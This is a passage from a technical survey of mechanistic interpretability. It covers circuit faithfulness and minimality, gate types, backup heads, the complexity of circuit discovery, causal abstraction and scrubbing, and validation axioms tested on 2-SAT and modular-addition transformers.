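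Head 0.1 may be steadier than these failed proofs suggest. Without any disturbance, it already behaved as expected on only 36 of the 60 sentences, while head 0.10 did so on all 60. The regions are also very small. The study estimates that even changes two to four times as large cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so no region contains a second sentence.

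## Whether every part of a circuit is needed

The full model passes every test of faithfulness, because these tests compare a circuit's behavior with that of the full model. A circuit is an explanation because it leaves parts of the model out, so researchers also want circuits to be minimal. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network of six components.

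### Six components and an XOR

The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and its components compute

v₁ = x₂,
v₂ = v₃ = x₁,
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,
v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components. Since v₂ and v₃ cancel, v₄ and v₅ cancel, and v₆ is always 0, the output is x₂. A circuit keeps some components and sets the others to 0. It is faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

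| Components kept | x₁x₂ = 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all six | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| v₂, v₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| v₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| v₁, v₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| v₂, v₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| v₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. The full network qualifies because removing v₁ makes it output 0 on every input, even though another component, v₆, is useless. Hadad and colleagues use the circuit from v₁ to v₅ as their example of quasi-minimality, but that circuit also meets the next, stricter condition.

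A faithful circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. For example, {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal. Removing v₁ makes it output 0 for every input, and removing only v₂ or only v₃ makes it output x₁ ⊕ x₂. But v₂ and v₃ are each needed only to cancel the other, so removing both leaves {v₁}, which works perfectly.

Subset-minimality closes this gap by requiring that no proper subset of the circuit is faithful. The circuit {v₂, v₄} meets this condition because v₂ alone gives x₁, v₄ alone gives x₁ ⊕ x₂, and the empty circuit gives 0. However, the smallest faithful circuit in the network is {v₁}. It is cardinally minimal, meaning that no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components.

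The network has 64 possible circuits, of which 16 are faithful. All 16 are quasi-minimal, 8 are locally minimal, 5 are subset-minimal and 1 is cardinally minimal.

### What edge necessity leaves open

Somani's edge necessity requires that each edge e have a witness, which is an input on which removing e changes the decision. If the circuit is equivalent to its reference program, removing e breaks that equivalence, because the two then differ on the witness. Conversely, if removing e breaks the equivalence, any input on which the two differ is a witness. For an equivalent circuit, edge necessity is therefore the same as local minimality, with edges as the components and equivalence as the test of faithfulness. Somani notes that this is not global minimality, and the difference can be large. In the XOR network, the circuit from v₁ to v₅ is locally minimal even though one of its five components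 would be enough.

The three-edge quote circuit doesn't have this problem because it is a chain. Cutting any one edge makes it fail, and cutting two or three leaves the logits with no more information about the prompt than cutting one, so the circuit is subset-minimal. The six-edge bracket circuit in the small model may have parallel paths, but it has only 64 subsets of edges. Running each subset on all 128 prompts would take 8,192 runs and show whether the circuit is subset-minimal. The 340-edge bracket circuit has 2³⁴⁰ subsets, which is too many to test.

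### When adding a component breaks a circuit

Checking every subset would be unnecessary if adding components to a faithful circuit never made it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness with this property monotonic. The test is not monotonic for the XOR network, where {v₁} is faithful, {v₁, v₂} is not, and {v₁, v₂, v₃} is. It can also be non-monotonic for ordinary ReLU networks. In a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1, removing any one term changes the output, but removing the first two together does not.

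Monotonicity matters for the greedy search that Hadad and colleagues used on the image networks, which removes one component at a time. On the XOR network, this search removes only v₆, whatever order it tries the components in, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. It therefore returns five components, although one would be enough.

With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contains a component i. The search kept i because the circuit it had at that point failed the test without i. The search only removes components, so that failed circuit contains every subset of the final circuit that lacks i. If any of these subsets were faithful, monotonicity would make the failed circuit faithful too, which is a contradiction. Every proper subset of the final circuit lacks at least one component, so none of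 them is faithful.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a test combining input robustness and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The first is that the region of inputs, Z, lies inside Z′, the region that supplies values for components outside the circuit. The second is that the component values are closed under concatenation, meaning that if some components take their values from one input in Z′ and the rest take theirs from another, a single input in Z′ must produce the same combination.

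The proof compares a circuit C with the circuit C′ formed by adding a component i to C. When C′ runs on an input z, component i takes its value from z, and everything outside C′ takes its value from some z′. Under the two conditions, the components outside C are also allowed to take these values. C can therefore produce every output that C′ can produce on z, so if C always stays within the tolerance, C′ does too.

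The XOR network is not closed under concatenation, because v₂ always equals v₃ on any given input. Taking the values outside the circuit from all four inputs, instead of setting them to 0, doesn't help. The circuit {v₁} still works because the outside values cancel. If the circuit also includes v₂, then v₂ comes from x while v₃ comes from another input z, so the output is x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ z₁, which is often wrong.

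Letting every component outside the circuit vary independently would make the test monotonic, but much stricter in this network. Any of the first five components would then flip the output if left out of the circuit, so the smallest faithful circuit would grow from one component to five.

The closure condition is also very hard to meet in a network with several layers. It requires that the first-layer values from one image can occur together with a second-layer neuron's value from any other image in the region. But if that neuron takes input only from the first layer, the first-layer values determine its value, so it must have the same value on every image in the region. The MNIST network has two hidden layers and an output layer, so the theorem almost certainly does not cover it. The test may still be monotonic for this network, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

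### Blocking sets and a lower bound on size

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be larger than necessary. Suppose a circuit produces a behaviour if it contains component *a*, or both *b* and *c*. A greedy search that starts by testing *a* will remove it, because *b* and *c* are enough. The search then has to keep both *b* and *c*, although *a* alone would have been enough.

One can detect this by looking for blocking sets. A set of components is blocking if every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. If the test is monotonic, a set is blocking exactly when removing it from the full network breaks the behaviour. In the example, no single component is blocking, but {a, b} and {a, c} are. Every faithful circuit is a hitting set for the blocking sets, meaning that it includes at least one component from each. The smallest hitting set here is {a}, and because it is faithful, it is also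 the smallest faithful circuit.

A partial list of blocking sets is also useful because no faithful circuit can be smaller than the list's smallest hitting set, though that set might not be faithful itself. Finding a smallest hitting set is another NP-complete problem, but modern solvers can often solve it.

This bound can be badly wrong without monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of the first five components breaks the full network, so each looks like a blocking set on its own. The smallest hitting set then has five members, and the method would give an incorrect lower bound of five components for a faithful circuit.

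Hadad and colleagues tried these methods on 50 images with the 34-neuron MNIST network. A circuit's output had to stay within a tolerance of 2 for every image within 0.01 of the original, while components outside the circuit took values from images within 0.012. The quickest method, a binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit, needs about six tests for 34 neurons, while a single greedy pass needs 34. Repeating the greedy pass until no more neurons can be removed guarantees local minimality under any test of faithfulness, but can take up to 595 tests. The search for blocking sets covered sets of up to three neurons, as many as 6,579 per image, and the researchers split it across 14 parallel workers.

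Binary search finished first but produced the largest circuits. Greedy search produced smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was slowest. No circuit was smaller than its hitting-set bound. Some greedy circuits matched the bound, and some hitting sets were faithful. Monotonicity would predict these results, but they don't prove it, so calling those circuits the smallest possible requires an additional assumption. The bound also depends on showing that each blocking set breaks the behaviour, and a query that times out doesn't show this.

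### When either of two paths is enough

Minimality can conflict with completeness. Suppose a network can perform a task using either component a alone or components b and c together. The smallest faithful circuit, {a}, leaves out the backup, b and c. Removing any one of the three from the full network changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

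Faithful circuits can also have almost nothing in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under a linear approximation, that two sets of edges with little overlap both preserve accuracy if their contributions to the logits differ by less than half the model's margin. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are in trained models. Makou and colleagues propose that circuit searches sample from a family of interchangeable circuits, and that different inputs can therefore lead to different circuits for the same behaviour.

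Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, 2025) trace much of this incompleteness to how a component combines its inputs. They call a component an AND gate if it affects the output only when all its inputs are intact, an OR gate if one intact input is enough, and an ADDER gate if each input contributes separately.

Chen and colleagues tell these gates apart by patching in two directions. Noising starts with a normal run and replaces one edge's value with its value from an altered prompt. Denoising starts with a run on the altered prompt and restores one edge's normal value. Noising either edge of an OR gate has little effect, because the other edge still works, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back. An AND gate shows the reverse pattern, and the edges of an ADDER gate have an effect in both directions. They therefore classify edges found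 only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER.

They measure one pair of edges of each type on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Each measurement is the receiving component's effect on the output, given as KL divergence, which is larger the more two probability distributions differ.

| Gate | Both edges kept | Only the first kept | Only the second kept | Neither kept |
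|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The numbers fit the three definitions very well, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the classification was bound to produce roughly this pattern. With two edges, noising already compares the first column with the middle two, and denoising compares the last column with the middle two.

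Most methods for finding circuits use only noising. With noising alone, a greedy search keeps just one edge of an OR gate, because removing one edge makes the other necessary. The order of the search determines which edge it keeps. Methods that estimate every edge's effect from gradients in the normal run tend to miss both edges. Adding denoising to a method at most doubles its running time.

Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing the circuit from the full model and checking how well the model still performs the task. If the test is monotonic, this checks whether the circuit is a blocking set. They prefer this to the criterion Wang and colleagues used in 2022 because its results vary much less than those from a small sample of subsets. However, the new test can also miss omissions. In the earlier example, removing {a, b} stops the behaviour, so {a, b} counts as complete even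 though it leaves out c. More generally, removing one edge of an AND gate disables the gate, so a circuit can pass the test without including the gate's other edges.

The table shows the model's accuracy on the indirect-object task after each 1,000-edge circuit is removed. Lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 40% | 34% | 33% |
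| Gradient estimates | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Learned masks | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Most of the improvement comes from denoising alone. However, circuits found by denoising alone work clearly worse in isolation than those found by noising, while circuits found using both work about as well. Using both also makes circuits from different random seeds more similar to each other.

The gates are consistent with the earlier analysis of this task. OR gates usually join heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one later head, while AND gates tend to join heads with different roles.

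But the classification depends on how many edges each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER edges end up in the AND group, so Chen and colleagues keep the same number from each. They also acknowledge that the method cannot identify XOR gates. Changing either input of an XOR gate always changes its output, so both searches would find the edges and the method would classify them as ADDER edges.

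### Backups that are inactive until needed

Some backups do nothing in a normal run. Suppose a main component normally outputs 1, and its backup outputs 1 minus the main component's value. The backup then outputs 0, like a component irrelevant to the task, and outputs 1 only when the main component fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that activations, gradients and the effects of single ablations in the intact model can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant component.

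To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of main components. The heads whose effect grows most are the most likely backups. They tested this on the indirect-object circuit, where Wang and colleagues had already identified eight backups for the three main Name Mover Heads. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

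Adding the highest-ranked heads to the original circuit reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the gap remained. The method also requires the researcher to already know the main components, which would be possible for the backup route in Somani's quote task but not for a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

Some behaviours may have no compact backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use for the concept of animacy and ran the same search on what was left. The best new circuits had faithfulness near zero. The study notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over a very large number of edges.

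### How hard these questions are to answer

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examine how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with network size. They study MLPs with single neurons as components, and consider both local questions, about given inputs, and global questions, about every possible input.

| Question | Local | Global |
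|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include a member of every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit is quasi-minimal, and which neuron breaks it? | polynomial time | open |

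For an NP-complete problem, one can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known algorithm finds an answer quickly in every case. Checking a small circuit on one input takes a single run. The global version is harder because even checking a proposed circuit means searching for an input on which it fails. It belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. For coNP problems, one can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". A single harmful removal, for example, proves that the output is not robust, but there may be no short proof that it is.

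The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit's size is limited. Adolfi and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. A binary search puts the neurons in any order and removes the first half. If the rest is still faithful, it removes more, and otherwise it restores some. After about ten tests for 1,000 neurons, it reaches a point where removing one more neuron breaks the circuit. The circuit may still contain hundreds of useless neurons, since the search identifies only one that matters. The tests are also fast only if each one runs the circuit on a given input, because testing a continuous region of inputs is a hard verification problem.

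Checking robustness is also manageable when the set H is small. Ten neurons have 1,024 subsets, and one can test them all on a given input, however large the rest of the network is. The global version also requires the number of input neurons to be small.

Adolfi and colleagues use their results to explain why circuits that look faithful in experiments often fail elsewhere. They argue that current greedy methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but cannot be expected to solve the harder problems. This plausibly explains why circuits contain unnecessary parts. It explains unfaithfulness less convincingly, because researchers who tested a circuit on a few hundred sentences may simply not have tested the ones where it fails.

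The hardness results rule out an algorithm that is both fast and correct for every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the local questions into logical constraints that existing solvers can handle. They doubt that trained networks have a structure that makes the general problem easy, and cite the mixed record of existing search methods. But a greedy search can fail on a problem that an exact solver would handle well. For example, it fails on the XOR network, which has only 64 circuits, few enough to check by hand in a few minutes.

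## Checking each intermediate step in 2-SAT and modular-addition transformers

Even the smallest faithful circuit is only a list of parts. Researchers usually also want to know what each part computes. Comparing outputs cannot settle this, as two tiny networks show. Each has two input bits, a and b, and two hidden neurons, p and q:

network A: p = ReLU(a + b), q = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = p − 2q
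network B: p = ReLU(a − b), q = ReLU(b − a), output = p + q

If an output above 0.5 counts as 1, both networks compute XOR correctly on all four inputs. Suppose someone explains them with the program

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b),

where p represents a OR b, and q represents a AND b. The program also computes XOR, so it is equivalent to both networks. It describes the inner steps of A reasonably well, but it is wrong about B, where p is positive only if a is 1 and b is 0.

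### Copying a value from one run into another

An interchange intervention can tell the two networks apart. The researcher copies a value from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), makes the same swap in the program, and checks whether the network and the program give the same answer.

Let the source be (1,1) and the base (0,0). XOR is 0 for both. In the program, a OR b is 1 on the source and a AND b is 0 on the base, so copying the source's OR value into the base run gives 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1. In network A, p is 2 on the source and q is 0 on the base, so the output after the swap is 2, which counts as 1, as predicted. In network B, p is 0 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the output stays at 0.

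Network A agrees with the program on all 16 combinations of base and source, and B agrees on 10. The proportion of agreement is called interchange intervention accuracy, so A scores 100% and B scores 63%. Swapping the OR value changes the program's answer in only 5 of the 16 cases, so a neuron connected to nothing would score 11 out of 16, which is better than B. B's score is therefore not even partial support for the explanation. Even a perfect score does not single out one explanation, because several different algorithms can reach it in very small networks.

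The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule that translates their values into a value of the variable. Let τ translate the state of the whole network in this way, and let ω translate a change made inside the network into the matching change to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted change i,

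τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

In network A, p counts the ones in the input. The translation turns both 1 and 2 into "true", which is acceptable because the difference between them never affects the network's answer. No such translation exists for network B, because its p is 0 on both (0,0) and (1,1), but a OR b is false on the first and true on the second.

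Geiger and colleagues give a larger example, a network that receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then compares the two results. They set the network's weights by hand to implement this algorithm and confirmed by running code that the equation holds for every permitted change. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 81² = 6,561 combinations for swapping one intermediate result and 81³ = 531,441 for swapping both. When they trained a network on the same task, the algorithm was not apparent from the weights. They found variables that behaved like the algorithm's only after learning a rotation of the neurons' values.

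### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions often change the symbolic value and check for a predicted change in the answer. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes as many swaps as possible at once, using only those that should preserve the model's performance if the explanation is right. Working backwards from the output, it replaces each activation with its value on a random input that is equivalent under the explanation. Any part that is irrelevant under the explanation gets its value from an arbitrary input.

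In the XOR program, the input (0,1) makes a OR b true and a AND b false. Scrubbing can therefore take p from (1,1), where the OR is also true, and q from (0,0), where the AND is also false. Network A then outputs 2, which still gives the answer 1, but Network B outputs 0, which is wrong.

This is a demanding test for larger models. Redwood Research applied it to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, using an explanation that combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The scrubbed model kept 72% of its performance, on a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled labels. Less specific versions of the explanation kept 84% and 88% because they permit fewer swaps. For induction heads, a simple textbook explanation recovered only 35%, and the researchers had to add several pathways to reach 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that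 results like these led the team to abandon interpretability research.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because errors can cancel. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) built a model that adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1. The false explanation is that the model ignores this number, so scrubbing replaces it at random. Half the time the number doesn't change and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time the error falls to 0, and a quarter of the time it rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation gets a perfect score, although checking individual inputs would expose it.

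Scrubbing can also miss a wrong intermediate step. Suppose a model uses the reciprocal 1/x of a positive input x, but the explanation says it uses x. Scrubbing swaps the activation only with activations from inputs that have the same x, and these have the same reciprocal, so nothing changes. A more detailed explanation reduces this problem. According to a reply to the post, scrubbing could distinguish two sorting algorithms if the explanation divided the sorting into several steps.

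### Translating in both directions

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the intermediate states of the model and the explanation. The paper's method divides both into the same number of consecutive steps. It comes from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by tracking simplified versions of their values. After step i, an abstraction map αᵢ translates the model's activations into the explanation's symbols, and a concretization map γᵢ translates symbols back into activations.

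Let M(x) be the model's answer on input x, Tᵢ(x) its activations after i steps, and Rᵢ the part of the model after step i. Let Hᵢ(x) be the explanation's symbols after i steps, and hᵢ its step i alone. Each of the four tests is an axiom that must hold at every step, with an error rate of at most ε, for inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution.

Prefix equivalence requires that

Pr[αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x)] ≥ 1 − ε.

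The explanation runs from the input up to step i, and its symbols must match those decoded from the model. In network B, the two hidden neurons have the same values on (0,0) and (1,1), so with any αᵢ the decoded symbols must be wrong on at least one of these inputs. Since the four possible inputs are equally likely, the symbols fail to match at least a quarter of the time.

Component equivalence tests one step at a time:

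Pr[αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε.

Here hᵢ starts from the symbols decoded from the model's own previous activations, so a mistake in an earlier step of the explanation does not affect the test of this one. This helps locate the faulty step.

Both of these tests could succeed with information that the model stores but never uses. The other two check the effect on the answer. Prefix replaceability requires that

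Pr[M(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε.

The explanation replaces the model's first i steps, γᵢ turns its symbols into activations, and the rest of the model runs on those. If later steps depend on something the symbols leave out, the answer may change. Component replaceability does the same for a single step:

Pr[M(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x)))))] ≥ 1 − ε.

The prefix tests are needed because small errors can accumulate. If each of i steps has an error rate of at most ε, the first i steps together are wrong at most iε of the time. With an error rate of 5% and 20 steps, this bound reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Even if the errors were independent, all 20 steps would be right only about 36% of the time. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar bound only by assuming that every step of the model is invertible and that γᵢ exactly reverses αᵢ.

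### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

2-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "this or that". For example, (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) is satisfiable, because making x₁ true satisfies both clauses. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. The model takes the formula as text, outputs a token for "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and is right on 99.76% of test formulas.

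The 2-SAT model is explained as a parser followed by an exhaustive search. In the first layer, the second literal of each clause (a variable or its negation) attends mainly to itself and to the first literal, which gathers the clause into one position. The second layer reads mostly from those positions.

The search takes place in the second layer's MLP. Only 34 of its 512 neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all of them push towards "satisfiable". Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and each of these neurons tends to activate when particular assignments satisfy the formula. The output layer then acts roughly like a logical OR, outputting "satisfiable" if any of the neurons is active enough.

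The researchers wrote two versions of the neuron rules. The simple version gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that it activates if at least one of them satisfies the formula. The other version uses small decision trees, which can include exceptions. For example, under the simple rule, neuron 36 should activate if TTFFF satisfies the formula, where T and F are the values of the five variables in order. The tree adds the condition that FTFTF must not satisfy it.

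α₁ decodes the first layer by comparing the activation at each clause's second literal with a typical activation for every possible clause and picking the closest match. α₂ counts an activation above 0.5 as true for each of the 34 neurons. γ₂ maps in the other direction, setting neurons predicted to be active to 2 and the rest of the MLP's neurons to 0. The table gives upper bounds on the error rates.

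| Step | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.0000374 | 0.0000374 | 0.0418 | 0.0418 |
| Neurons, simple lists | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| Neurons, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Output, simple lists | 0.0029 | 0.0043 | 0.0029 | 0.0043 |
| Output, decision trees | 0.0128 | 0.0043 | 0.0128 | 0.0043 |

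The parser matched the first layer on every test formula if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause. If the order must also match, the error bound is 0.849. Ignoring the order is reasonable because the order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer. Replacing the first layer with the parser still changed about 4% of the answers, so the activations it inserts lack something that the second layer sometimes uses.

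The simple lists are worse than the trees at predicting the neurons but better at predicting the answer. In the neuron test, a formula counts as an error if even one of the 34 predictions is wrong. If the neurons' errors were independent, bounds of 0.309 and 0.182 would correspond to about 1.1% and 0.6% per neuron.

The published rules explain the reversal in the final answers. Together, the simple lists include all 32 assignments, so the simple explanation predicts that some neuron will activate whenever a formula is satisfiable, which makes it a perfect 2-SAT solver. In the trees, TFTFF and TTTFT appear only as exceptions, so neither one ever triggers a predicted activation. If TFTFF is the only assignment that satisfies a formula, the tree version wrongly classifies the formula as unsatisfiable.

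This makes 0.0029 much weaker evidence about the mechanism. A perfect solver disagrees with the model exactly when the model is wrong, which happened on 0.24% of the original test formulas. Any other correct 2-SAT algorithm, including one that never tries all the assignments, would get the same score on final answers. The evidence for exhaustive search has to come from the neurons, where the simple version is less accurate.

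### The choice of 2 for an active neuron

The replaceability results also depend on the activation value that γ₂ assigns to "true". If that value is 0.5, the threshold that α₂ uses, the error bound rises from 0.0128 to 0.249 for the trees and from 0.0029 to 0.135 for the simple lists.

The reason is in the output layer. Before the MLP contributes, the second layer's attention lowers the score for "satisfiable" by up to about 6. Each of the 34 neurons then raises it by at least 2.9 times its activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 adds at least 5.8, about enough to decide the answer, but one with an activation of 0.5 may add only 1.45. In the real model, it may take several moderately active neurons together to offset the attention's effect.

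Choosing 2 therefore makes the output layer behave more like an OR than it would on weaker activations. However, the component equivalence test of the output layer decodes the neurons' real activations with the 0.5 threshold and applies an OR, without using γ₂. The result disagrees with the model at most 0.43% of the time, so an OR is a good summary of how the model's answer relates to its neurons, even though the weights add up the activations.

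### Adding errors on purpose

To see what the component tests miss, Palumbo and colleagues altered their own explanation so that the parser had a 1% chance of replacing each clause with a random one. With ten clauses, this should affect about 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of formulas, and the measured bound for the parser was close to that.

With the decision trees, the component equivalence bounds for the two later steps stayed at 0.182 and 0.0043, because those tests bypass the faulty parser. The prefix equivalence bounds rose from 0.182 to 0.212 for the neurons and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 for the final answer. The prefix tests therefore detected the effect of the parser's errors on later steps, and also showed that most of these errors did not change the final answer. A formula can remain satisfiable after one of its clauses changes, and the final OR gives the same result whether one neuron is active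 or several. Adding up the component errors would have greatly overstated the error in the explanation's answers.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The other test case is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means that the result wraps around to 0 after 112. They had already worked out its algorithm in 2023. The model represents the inputs a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies, then combines them with identities such as

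cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

Σ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52,

and chooses the highest. All five cosines equal 1 only if c is the correct answer, so no other c can match its score.

Nanda and colleagues had tested the individual steps, but not whether the steps still matched when run in sequence. Palumbo and colleagues added those tests. Because the intermediate values here are continuous, two of them almost never agree exactly, so the equality tests need a rule for which values count as equal.

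For the combined sines and cosines, rounding to one decimal place gave the maximum error rate of 1. The researchers then counted two states as equal if the remaining steps of both the model and the explanation treated them the same way. Under this rule there were no mismatches, and the upper bound on the error rate was 0.000335.

Neither result is easy to interpret. The state consists of ten numbers, and the test fails if even one disagrees. Values of 0.149 and 0.151 round differently, so an error rate of 1 shows that the representation is inexact but not by how much. The other rule ignores any difference that has no later effect, which makes the test of an internal state much closer to a test of the output. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the equivalence tests can validate. Measuring the average numerical difference would be more informative than either rule.

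### What the error bounds guarantee

All these bounds use the Clopper-Pearson method, which suits any test that counts passes and failures. Suppose an explanation fails on k of n random inputs. The upper bound is the largest error rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing k failures or fewer. If there are no failures, it solves

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so that ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The parser made no errors on 80,000 formulas, which gives an upper bound of 0.0000374 on its error rate. The calculation assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution in question. The 95% confidence applies to each bound separately, not to the table as a whole.

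Even this low error rate allows many failures. If each of the 20 literals in a formula can be any of ten, there are 10²⁰ formulas. If all were equally likely, an error rate of 0.0000374 would allow almost 4 quadrillion failures. The bound also doesn't apply to formulas from another source, such as 2-SAT problems derived from timetables.

The study does contain a few claims about every formula. The researchers calculated the largest and smallest attention scores that the weights allow, which showed that, in the first layer, the final colon always gives each token between 2.09% and 2.85% of its attention. This result has no exceptions because it doesn't rely on sampling, but it is much narrower than the claim that the layer parses clauses.

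Sampling was hardly necessary for modular addition, which has only 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers to test. The reported bound corresponds to testing about 8,940 pairs without a failure. Testing the rest would take little time and could replace the bound with a proof.

### The dispute with causal abstraction

Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as complementary to causal abstraction but criticize how researchers apply it. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, so it does not directly check whether an internal state matches the explanation. They also object that causal abstraction has no counterpart to γ. Reversing the abstraction map to obtain one is often impractical because many activations can correspond to one symbol.

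Defenders have a good answer to the first criticism in theory, because the definition in *Causal Abstraction* compares the whole translated state, including intermediate variables. The definition also has a graded version, in which researchers choose how to measure similarity, and interchange intervention accuracy is only one special case. Researchers could use this version to measure how far apart two sets of sines and cosines are, which the axioms' exact equality cannot do. Geiger and colleagues also treat abstract interpretation, the source of the axioms, as a special case of their framework. But the first criticism still applies to studies that report only output accuracy.

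The lack of a γ is partly an advantage. Interchange interventions insert activations that the model produced on some input, so nobody has to decide whether "true" should be 0.5 or 2. They also test combinations of intermediate values that the four axioms miss, because the axioms run the explanation only on ordinary inputs. For example, no input to the XOR program makes a OR b false and a AND b true, but an interchange can create that combination, and we can then check whether the network responds as predicted.

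In the reciprocal example, the axioms reject the wrong explanation only if the translation maps are simple. No straight line passes through more than two points on the curve of 1/x, so a linear map cannot turn reciprocals back into the original numbers across a range of inputs. An unrestricted map could compute 1/x, and the wrong explanation would then pass all four tests. Some of the computation would be in the translation instead of the explanation, and the axioms do not measure how much.

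Backup components also remain a problem because they can hide the effect of replacing a part that the explanation gets wrong. Palumbo and colleagues propose an additional axiom that involves replacing several parts at once, but they have no efficient way to check it.

They also sketch how to apply the axioms to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, but do not score it because the published explanation is not specific enough. Wang and colleagues did not specify how the model combines the outputs of heads that do the same job, or whether the signal that suppresses the repeated name encodes the name, its position, or both.

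## Proving accuracy from an explanation of a Max-of-K transformer

The tests so far compare an explanation with the model, either step by step or at the output. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether an explanation can shorten a proof of the full model's accuracy. If the model has finitely many inputs, running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the model works. A good explanation should make most of those runs unnecessary. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by the length of the proof it allows and how much accuracy that proof still guarantees.

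### Finding the largest of four numbers

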